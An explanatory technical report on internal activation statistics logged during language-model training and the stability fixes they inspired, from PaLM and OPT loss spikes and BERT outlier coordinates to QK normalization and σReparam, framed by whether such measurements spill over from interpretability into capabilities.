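# Internal activation diagnostics and the training-stability fixes they led to

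## What can be measured inside a model during training, and why it matters for spillover

A large language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network's weights, billions of numbers that start out random, until the predictions become good. Training teams watch the loss most closely, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Many also log numbers from inside the network. An activation is any value the network computes between input and prediction, and an activation statistic summarizes such values during training, such as their maximum, norm, entropy or kurtosis.

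These statistics matter because the loss shows problems late. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, injected rounding errors into the attention computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern of its weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. During those steps, the loss and the overall gradient were still falling, so anyone watching only those would have thought the run was healthy.

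### One token through a layer

For each token in a text, the network looks up a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents a recent large network in which the vector has 6,144 coordinates and passes through 61 layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, which is why *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running sum as a residual stream. A layer adds to the stream twice, first from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

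Modern models normalize the input to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

yᵢ = xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stream can therefore grow from layer to layer without enlarging what the blocks receive. But normalization fixes only the overall length. One coordinate can still take up nearly all of it and reach a value close to the square root of the vector's width, about 90 for a width of 8,192.

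Inside the attention block, each of several heads multiplies the normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The head then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i:

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the width of the head's queries and keys, typically 128, and zᵢⱼ is the attention logit. The softmax function turns logits into attention weights, aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ), and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Another matrix maps this output back to the width of the stream.

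Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing. An attention logit is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key weights quadruples it. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspect that this quadratic dependence lets attention logits grow uncontrollably. The usual remedy, QK normalization, rescales queries and keys before multiplying them.

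Most current models use a SwiGLU feed-forward block. For an input x, it computes (SiLU(xA) ⊙ xB)C, where A, B and C are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. Because the block multiplies two functions of the same input, a moderately large input can produce a very large output.

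Many of the largest models have a mixture of experts, each a SwiGLU block, instead of a single feed-forward block. A small router matrix scores the experts, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and only the top few experts run. The K2 flagship runs 8 of its 192 routed experts, plus one that is always on, so about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters are active for each token.

After the last layer, one more matrix maps the stream to a score, called an output logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these logits into predicted probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

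### From gradient to new weights

The gradient g gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. Adam, the standard choice for about a decade, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, sets out its AdamW version, which in slightly different letters is:

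m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

u ← β₂u + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m̂ / (√û + ε)

The hats mark a correction for averages that start at zero. Dividing by √û makes a weight with consistently small gradients move about as far per step as one with large gradients. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step.

Nearly all training runs also use warm-up and gradient clipping. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, because Adam's averages are unreliable at first. Gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a threshold. The K2 flagship used a clipping threshold of 1.0, a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.073, and a peak learning rate of 0.00014, reached after 4,500 steps. At that peak, weight decay shrinks the weights by about one part in 100,000 per step.

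Muon, which dates from 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry. It accumulates momentum M, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so that all the singular values in Σ become approximately one. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), this is meant to make the model learn in rare directions as well as in the dominant few. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that embeddings, biases and normalization parameters stay on AdamW. *On MUON optimization* (2026) finds that the top-scoring models with a disclosed optimizer were all trained with Muon, its variants or AdamW, and that the Muon family is overrepresented.

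This arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which have exponent bits that set their range (how large or small a value can be) and fraction bits that set their precision (how finely they can distinguish neighboring values). FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. FP16 has 5 and 10, and overflows above 65,504. BF16, the usual format for training, keeps the range of FP32 but has only 7 fraction bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The size of activations matters partly because larger values are rounded more coarsely.

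### The usual statistics

| Statistic | Formula | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum attention logit | largest qᵢ · kⱼ / √d in a head or layer | A sustained rise: queries and keys are growing and the softmax is saturating |
| Attention entropy | −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ, averaged over tokens i | Near zero: one token gets almost all the weight. Near log N: attention is even over N tokens |
| Activation norm | √(Σ xᵢ²) for one token's vector | A sharp rise on a few tokens: extreme values in the residual stream |
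| Kurtosis | mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴, divided by σ⁴ | About 3 for a bell curve; close to the vector's width if one coordinate dominates |
| Gradient norm | √(Σ gᵢ²) over all weights | A jump: an unstable step or odd data. A fall toward Adam's ε: updates shrink and learning stalls |

These measurements need careful interpretation, because a fall in attention entropy can be part of ordinary learning rather than a sign of trouble. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public intermediate checkpoints, *$S^3$* (2026) finds that attention entropy falls only in roughly the first 2% of training and then levels off.

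Sharp attention also does not need logits in the thousands. For one token out of N to receive an attention share of at least 1 − ε, the gap between the largest and smallest logit must be at least log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) (*Learning Less Is More*, 2026). For a 99% share among 8,192 tokens, this minimum gap is under 14.

The maximum attention logit at which training becomes unstable depends on the cause of the instability. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained 540-million-parameter models 20 times per setting and recorded this maximum at step 1,000. Settings became unstable above about 4,000 when the cause was an excessive learning rate, but above about 1,800 when it was random tokens in the data. A reading of 2,500 would therefore be tolerable in the first case and a bad sign in the second, which makes the statistic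 more useful for diagnosis than as a general warning of instability.

Activation size varies even more between healthy models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 open checkpoints. The largest values ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it, and in 22 of the 24 checkpoints the largest value was in the residual stream. The Gemma value would overflow FP16. With 8-bit integers, if 127 steps have to cover values up to 700,000, each step is about 5,500 wide, so the typical activation in the same vector, around 31, rounds to zero.

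Some statistics are poor guides because they can change when the module's behavior doesn't. One example is the similarity between a router's weight vectors, which teams have monitored as a sign of redundant experts. Huang and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every expert's weights raises the similarity without changing any routing decision. They prefer the entropy of the routing probabilities for each token, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Other statistics, such as the maximum attention logit, are hard to obtain. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention, never stores the full table of logits, so finding the maximum requires changing the program or repeating the calculation.

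Interpretability researchers also use these statistics. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations encode how recently it trained on something. The statistics computed in the paper include the norm, maximum and kurtosis of each activation vector.

### Slow divergence, loss spikes and the bill

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, which may reverse by itself or ruin the run. In slow divergence, the loss drifts upward and does not recover. Working definitions vary. The K2 Team flags a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. Zhang and colleagues count a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its best value for at least 600 steps.

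The two can be hard to tell apart. In one episode on the K2 flagship, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and had not settled 433 steps later, when that branch of the run ended. The episode was too short to meet the 600-step rule, but a later rollback erased the branch anyway. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the preceding model, describes rolling back only wide spikes, because narrow ones often correct themselves and every restart uses more compute.

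Slow divergence can waste more compute because it may appear late in training. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained two 404-million-parameter models with different learning rates. Their losses were nearly identical for most of the run, but then the loss of the model with the higher rate began to climb and never recovered. The cause was drift in the output logits, whose average Adam tends to push steadily away from zero. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In BF16, however, large logits lose the small differences that determine the prediction. In a test on smaller models, the run entirely in BF16 failed first and a mixed-precision run failed later. An FP32 run stayed stable even though its logits grew too, so logit growth was a warning sign only in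 combination with the number format.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, at a reported rental cost of $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A run that fails near the end wastes most of such a budget. Even a successful run can lose a lot of work to instability. Engineers and automatic monitors rolled the K2 flagship back 40 times during pretraining. *K2-Horizon* records that the deepest rollback went back 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

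The final run is also only part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest was spent finding out what works. A company that can learn this from somebody else's paper may avoid some of that expense, and Denain and Wu list publications among the ways ideas reach competitors.

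### Spillover and counterfactual impact

Spillover here means capability progress that results from research done for understanding or safety. For example, it is spillover if a researcher who wants to understand why attention heads focus on the first token finds a cause, and a company uses that finding to train a better model. If the company's own engineers had found the same cause while trying to fix a failing training run, that would be capabilities research, even though it involved looking inside the model.

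Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a piece of research and what would have happened without it. If engineers would have found the same fix by trial and error six months later, the researcher's contribution was to bring it forward by roughly six months, however elegant the explanation. Counterfactual impact can therefore be small for a widely adopted fix and large for an obscure measurement.

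Researchers often give safety as the purpose of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but its supporters and critics have long argued over whether it also speeds up capabilities. That argument seldom gives much attention to training-stability work, which also relies on measurements taken inside the model. Whether these measurements have advanced capabilities more than the debate assumes depends on who made the discoveries and why, whether the fixes needed those discoveries, and whether logging a maximum or a norm counts as interpretability. It also matters what safety researchers gain from the same measurements, since a benefit to capabilities is easier to accept when safety benefits too.

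## 2018–2022: loss spikes in large runs, idle attention heads and outlier coordinates

Between 2018 and 2022, two lines of research developed with little contact. Engineers training the first language models above 100 billion parameters ran into loss spikes and mainly wanted to finish their runs. Other researchers, several of them linguists, examined much smaller, already trained models to learn how they represent language. They found attention heads that seemed to do nothing and coordinates with unusually large values, but they were not studying training stability.

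### Rollbacks, restarts and skipped batches

The training loss of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in 2022, spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers responded to each spike by going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch of data that had triggered it. The run took about two months, which made debugging at full scale expensive, as the HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol* points out.

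When the PaLM team started from a different checkpoint and trained on the batches that had surrounded a spike, the loss did not spike. The spikes therefore came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the network. Later work supports this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, links many spikes to long runs of repeated text, but the same text could cause a spike in one data order and none after reshuffling. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) adds that spikes depend on the random initial weights. In small models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batch and reverting the optimizer's state only postponed the next spike. Skipping batches therefore got the PaLM run past each spike, but probably left the network as prone to spikes as before.

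Meta AI trained the OPT models so that outside researchers could freely study a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training the largest version, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Early in training, they also cut the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent, but learning soon stalled.

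The OPT team monitored statistics from inside the run. Training in FP16 multiplies the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients do not round to zero, and the software lowers this factor whenever gradients overflow. The team noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor dropped rapidly to zero and the norm of the final layer's activations rose sharply. They therefore chose restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activation norm fell, though this did not explain why the activations grew. They also dropped some data sources, partly because these made the gradient norm spike in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This was an early case of using a small model to predict problems in a large one. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full training logbook, which let other teams read about the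 failures as well as the result.

The most systematic search came from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, which also wanted an open model of about GPT-3's size. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, report more than 30 failed preliminary trials and months spent investigating spikes. They identified two problems that grow with scale. With the usual normalization at the input of each block, values in the residual stream became extremely large in deep layers. They switched to DeepNorm, which keeps the stream bounded by normalizing it after each addition. Attention logits also grew until they exceeded the range of FP16. BF16 could have represented them, but it used about 15% more memory in their tests and did not run on older GPUs, which they wanted to support.

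They also found that the gradient norm jumped a few steps before a collapse. *K2-Horizon* reports much the same for its 2026 flagship, whose gradient norm carried information only in the last ten steps before a spike. In GLM-130B the jumps usually came from the embedding layer, whose gradients early in training were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. The team replaced each embedding e with

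αe + (1 − α) · stop(e)

where stop(e) has the same value as e but passes no gradient back. The forward computation stays the same, while the gradient shrinks by the factor α. With α = 0.1, most spikes disappeared. The final run diverged only three times, late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped each time.

It is not obvious why this worked, because AdamW's rescaling should largely cancel a constant factor of 0.1. The factor does lower the overall gradient norm, which affects clipping, and that may be how it helped. Zeng and colleagues found the factor through what they call an empirical search. They had located the disturbance, which was more than the PaLM and OPT teams reported, but they could not fully explain the mechanism.

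### What z-loss penalizes

PaLM's training loss also contained a term called z-loss, which acts on the output logits. Write sⱼ for the output logit of vocabulary entry j, and Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) for the denominator of the final softmax. The model's log probability for entry j is then sⱼ − log Z, and the full loss is

−log p(correct token) + λ(log Z)², with λ = 0.0001

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not constrain the logits' overall level. Z-loss does, because the shift changes log Z. The penalty adds 0.01 nats to the loss when log Z is 10 and 1 nat when log Z is 100. Its derivative with respect to sⱼ is 2λ · log Z · pⱼ, so it acts most strongly on the logits of tokens with the highest predicted probabilities.

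The penalty is zero at Z = 1, where each logit equals its log probability, but the logits need not be small. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that one solution sets every logit to minus the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about −10.8 for 50,000 entries. The penalty also affects positive and negative logits differently, because a single very large positive logit makes Z very large, whereas Z approaches zero only if every logit becomes very negative.

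*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) traces z-loss, a penalty used against diverging output logits, to Mesh TensorFlow, a Google software library from 2018. Chen and colleagues instead credit the PaLM team with identifying the divergence and introducing z-loss to counter it. The PaLM team reported that z-loss made training more stable, but PaLM's training loss still spiked about 20 times, so diverging output logits cannot have been the only problem. Z-loss is still in use, and Chen and colleagues cite recent tests by Marin, an open model-building project, in which removing it made results substantially worse.

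### Query-key normalization, for translation

A remedy for large attention logits already existed when the GLM-130B team ran into them. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues at Cyndx Technologies had proposed it in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) to improve translation for languages with little training data, not to stabilize large training runs. Their models had 31 to 48 million parameters.

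Their concern was that the softmax responds only to differences between logits. Logits of 760, 752 and 750 give the first token 99.96% of the attention, exactly as logits of 12, 4 and 2 do, although in relative terms the first three numbers are almost equal. Since a dot product has no upper limit, they conjectured that such gaps arise too easily and keep heads from learning to spread their attention. They divided each query and key by its length and multiplied the result by a learned number g:

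zᵢⱼ = g · (qᵢ · kⱼ) / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖kⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. It lies between −1 and 1, so no logit can exceed g in absolute value. Training starts with g = log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. For L = 72, the value in two of the paper's five datasets, g starts at about 12.3. Because g is learned, the limit can change during training, but large queries and keys alone can no longer inflate the logits.

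The evidence that QK normalization improves translation was modest. On five language pairs, the new model beat the previous best by an average of 0.928 points of BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with reference translations. Much of that average came from translation from Galician, which had only 10,000 training examples and gained 2.2 points, while the other four pairs gained between 0.45 and 0.68. The older model also used a different normalization layer elsewhere in the network, so QK normalization may not account for the whole gain.

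Two years later, Zeng and colleagues listed the remedies they knew for oversized attention logits: a rearranged attention computation, BF16, and an extra normalization of the embeddings. They did not list QK normalization, although it would have limited the logits by construction. Teams began adopting it for stability only in 2023. Henry and colleagues had hoped to learn what their change did to attention heads and planned to adapt methods from studies of BERT, a rare link between the two lines of research.

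### Attention heads with nothing to do

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in masked words. It became the standard subject for research on what language models learn. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook AI Research asked how much of the structure of language BERT's 144 attention heads had learned. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded all the attention weights.

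Some heads matched grammatical relations closely, including one that linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. But in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to the separator, a marker with no meaning of its own that the input format places at the end of each text. The separator occurs twice in a passage of about 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given it around 1/64.

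A head cannot attend to nothing, and Clark and colleagues suggested that the separator serves as a no-op, an instruction to do nothing. In the head specialized for direct objects, for example, words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. They found this explanation better than the alternative that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read. In that case, the separator's own attention should range widely, but over 90% of it went to separators.

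To test this, they computed how strongly BERT's loss depends on each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so changing it slightly barely affects the output. This supports the no-op reading but doesn't prove it, because a gradient describes only small changes. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) cites earlier work showing that BERT's start-of-text marker receives much of the attention even though its vector has the smallest norm. This also fits the no-op reading, because a large weight on a very small vector adds little.

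Clark and colleagues also computed the entropy of each head's attention. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word received more than about 10% of it. Clark and colleagues used entropy only to describe a finished model, but later researchers used it as a warning signal during training.

### A few very large coordinates

Three groups then found that a handful of coordinates dominate the vectors inside BERT and similar models. Luo and colleagues, who were studying the geometry of these vectors, found that in BERT's base version, which has 768 coordinates, the same coordinate held the smallest value in 96.6% of all vectors. They suspected that the cause was the positional embeddings, learned vectors that encode each token's position. To test this, they trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with and without positional embeddings, and only the version with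 them developed outlier coordinates.

That comparison is weak because the model without positional embeddings barely worked. It had no information about word order, and its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 354, against 4.3 for the normal version. The outliers may have been missing because the model performed so poorly.

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the University of Copenhagen found the same coordinates through pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network. They pruned to see which parts a model depends on. For most models, they looked for dimensions where both the LayerNorm scale and shift were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. They then set the scale and shift of those dimensions to zero in every layer and measured the loss, using randomly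 chosen dimensions as a control.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Loss, full model | Loss, random dimensions removed | Loss, outlier dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

BERT-base has about 110 million weights, and zeroing 48 of them nearly doubled its loss. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, scores fell by up to 44 points. The damage depended on the outliers sitting at the same coordinate in layer after layer, as well as on their size. Removing the same number of LayerNorm weights, chosen for the largest shifts anywhere in the network, raised the loss only to 3.42. The model could learn to do without the outliers, though. Removing the two outlier dimensions before training BERT on each GLUE task, rather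 than afterward, lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in Cornell's linguistics department, examined the reliability of cosine similarity, a common interpretability tool, in *All Bark and No Bite*. The cosine similarity between two vectors u and v, Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, another model of the period, a single coordinate supplied about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens, so comparisons there largely reflected that coordinate rather than word meaning. In the final layer, its mean value was 180, while the other coordinates averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation fixed most of the problem and brought the similarities closer to human judgments.

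When Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero, the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2 hardly changed. Their experiment differed from that of Kovaleva and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict theirs. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate in a single late layer, so the change could affect little of the remaining computation. Kovaleva and colleagues removed outliers in all layers at once, and they too found little harm when they removed them only in BERT's last layer. Luo and colleagues edited vectors already taken from the model. This improved sentence comparisons and made little difference to three classification tasks, but it could not show whether the model itself needed the outliers.

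These papers gave model builders conflicting advice. Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that encouraging outliers early on might speed up training or improve the model. Timkey and van Schijndel thought the most important next step was to design models that never develop outliers. Neither group knew why the outliers arose, so there was no way to choose between the two suggestions.

### Outliers that break 8-bit inference

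Outlier dimensions became an engineering problem when people tried to store and run large models in 8-bit integers, which need half the memory of 16-bit numbers. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues at the University of Washington, Facebook AI Research and Hugging Face wrote *LLM.int8()* (2022) to help people run the largest models on ordinary hardware. The simplest way to convert a matrix to 8-bit integers is to divide its numbers by the largest absolute value, multiply by 127 and round, so a single outlier can make many small values round to zero.

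This worked acceptably for models of up to a few billion parameters and then failed. For a 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 an 8-bit model half the size achieved. Giving every token's vector its own scale did not solve the problem, because the outliers sat in the same few coordinates for most tokens and so degraded nearly every vector.

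Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They chose 6 because handling all values of at least that magnitude separately stopped 8-bit models from losing accuracy. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Removing the outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for randomly chosen dimensions.

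The jump looks sudden at a particular size partly because of which models Dettmers and colleagues compared. The 6-billion-parameter model was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one came from Meta. When they plotted the same data against perplexity instead of size, outliers spread smoothly as models got better. They concluded that size was only one of several factors.

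Their workaround, mixed-precision decomposition, splits each matrix multiplication in two. If O is the set of dimensions that contain a value above the threshold, then

XW ≈ Σ over h in O of XₕWₕ (in 16 bits) + S · Σ over the other h of XₕWₕ (in 8 bits)

where Xₕ is column h of the activations, Wₕ is row h of the weights, and S converts the integer results back to their original scale. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such dimensions, so the 16-bit part added only about 0.1% to memory use. The perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45, and OPT-175B could run on a single server with eight consumer graphics cards.

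In this case, a measurement inside finished models led directly to a practical gain. Dettmers and colleagues write that their analysis of outliers was critical to designing the method, and they cite all three earlier outlier papers. But they were trying to find out why their own compression failed, and it is hard to say how much the earlier papers helped them. They left low-precision training, a harder problem than running a finished model, largely to later work.

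Dettmers and colleagues suggested that outliers might be destabilizing 16-bit training runs beyond 6.7 billion parameters. Once activations reach magnitudes around 60, they argued, a product of two large vectors can easily exceed the largest number that FP16 can hold. The OPT team had seen activation norms shoot up when the loss diverged, and the GLM-130B team had seen attention logits overflow. Both observations fit the hypothesis, but Dettmers and colleagues did not test it on a large training run.

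## 2023: attention logit growth, entropy collapse and normalized queries and keys

In 2022, the GLM-130B team saw attention logits grow beyond the range of FP16. In early 2023, a Google team training image models linked the same growth to another problem, in which each token's attention collapses onto a single other token. The team found the problem by plotting the logits and fixed it by adding a step that normalizes the queries and keys. Many open language models now use this step.

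### Divergence at 8 billion parameters

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. When Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues set out to train ViT-22B in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), the largest dense vision transformer had 4 billion parameters. Training became unstable at around 8 billion parameters, where the loss fell normally at first but began to climb steadily within about 2,000 steps.

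The attention logits of an 8-billion-parameter model quickly passed 50,000 in magnitude during training. In a head of width 128, which ViT-22B uses, a logit that large requires a query and a key that are each about 750 long, even if they point in the same direction. By comparison, a normalized vector of that width is about 11 long.

Their cure was to apply LayerNorm to the queries and keys before multiplying them:

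attention weights = softmax( LN(XW_Q) · LN(XW_K)ᵀ / √d )

Here X holds the input vectors, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged. Dehghani and colleagues credit the approach to investigations by their co-author Justin Gilmer and others. Those investigations were still unpublished when Wortsman and colleagues cited them that September.

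Normalization also allowed higher learning rates. Earlier vision transformers had needed lower learning rates as they grew, from 0.001 down to 0.0004. With normalized queries and keys, training at 0.001 was stable at every size the team retrained, and the advantage over the old recipe increased with size. The team thinks the higher learning rate explains this growing advantage, although the new runs also used lower numerical precision.

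### How long queries and keys disable a head

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) describe in *QUEST* how queries and keys can drive each other's growth. If attending to a token lowers the loss, training lengthens that token's key and the queries that match it. The gradient for a query is a combination of keys, and the gradient for a key is a combination of queries, so longer keys cause larger changes to queries, and vice versa. Wortsman and colleagues found that logits grew because queries and keys got longer, not because they came to point in more similar directions.

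The effect of large logits can be seen in an attention head with only two keys. If Δ is the first key's logit minus the second's, the first key gets the weight p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the derivative of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p).

| Logit gap Δ | Weight on the first key | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 100 | 1, to 43 decimal places | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

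The derivative at a gap of 10 is about 2,300 times smaller than at a gap of 2. At a gap of 100 it is effectively zero, so a head that puts nearly all its attention on the wrong token gets no gradient to correct the error.

Yet the gradient does not simply vanish. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the query is

p(1 − p) · [G · (v₁ − v₂)] · (k₁ − k₂)/√d

where G is the gradient with respect to the head's output. The first factor shrinks as the gap widens, but the last one grows with the keys. On most inputs the first factor wins and the head learns nothing. On the few inputs where the two logits nearly tie, p(1 − p) is close to 0.25 and long keys make the gradient very large. Training then receives long stretches of almost no signal, broken by violent corrections.

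Each correction also changes the logits more than it would in a healthy head. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, point out that one training step changes a logit by approximately (q · δk + δq · k)/√d, where δq and δk are the changes to the query and key. The same small changes therefore move the logit further when the query and key are long.

Rounding can add to the damage. Between 512 and 1,024, BF16 numbers are 4 apart, so logits of 999 and 1,001 both become 1,000, and attention weights that should be 12% and 88% come out equal. Near 50,000 the spacing is 256. This happens only if the program stores logits in BF16 before the softmax, as plain implementations do when they compute the full table of scores in BF16. FlashAttention and similar programs keep each block of logits in FP32 until the softmax is finished, although the queries and keys are usually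 already in BF16. Even so, Huang and colleagues cite work that traced a training failure to biased rounding errors in FlashAttention.

### Attention entropy and σReparam

A month after the ViT-22B paper, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple described the failure using a different statistic, attention entropy, which they logged throughout training (*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, 2023). In a well-tuned vision transformer, sharp dips in entropy coincided with fluctuations in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They saw the same pattern in translation and speech recognition and called it entropy collapse. It tended to occur with large gradients rather than vanishing ones.

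They also proved a lower bound on the entropy. Let T be the number of tokens, and let σ be the spectral norm (largest singular value) of W_K W_Qᵀ multiplied by that of XXᵀ. With β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1))), each token's attention entropy is at least

log(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) · β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

For 1,000 tokens, attention entropy is at most 6.91 nats. The lower bound is 6.40 nats when σ is 5, 0.48 when σ is 10, and 0.00004 when σ is 20. A modest increase in the weights can therefore remove nearly all of the guarantee against entropy collapse.

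The bound is more useful as an explanation than as an alarm threshold. Entropy can collapse when σ is large, but it doesn't have to, and in practice σ is far above 20. If LayerNorm gives each input of width 768 its standard length of √768, the spectral norm of XXᵀ alone is at least 768. Unless the weights are tiny, the minimum entropy that the bound guarantees is practically zero even in healthy models.

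Their remedy, σReparam, replaces every weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) · W

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of Ŵ is then exactly γ. This matters because Adam moves every entry of a matrix by a similar amount, and Zhai and colleagues show that the spectral norm of such an update grows at least with the square root of the matrix's width. In a wide layer, many small changes can add up to a large one. Under σReparam the spectral norm depends on a single number, which Adam changes no faster in a wide layer than in a narrow one.

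On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, a vision transformer diverged in seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With σReparam and no LayerNorm before the blocks, it trained in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. A simplified recipe without warm-up or weight decay reached 81.9% in 250 epochs (passes through the data), against 82.1% in 300 epochs for the usual recipe. The learned γ was essential for accuracy, since fixing the spectral norm instead gave stable training but only 69.8% accuracy.

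In translation models with 50 layers each in the encoder and decoder, all three ordinary runs failed and all three σReparam runs succeeded, but at 100 layers each, all three σReparam runs failed. Combining σReparam with DeepNorm, the normalization GLM-130B used, made all three 100-layer runs stable, whereas two of the three runs with DeepNorm alone had failed. However, the combined runs averaged 28.0 BLEU, below the 29.2 scored by the one stable run with DeepNorm alone.

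### Is low entropy a cause or a symptom?

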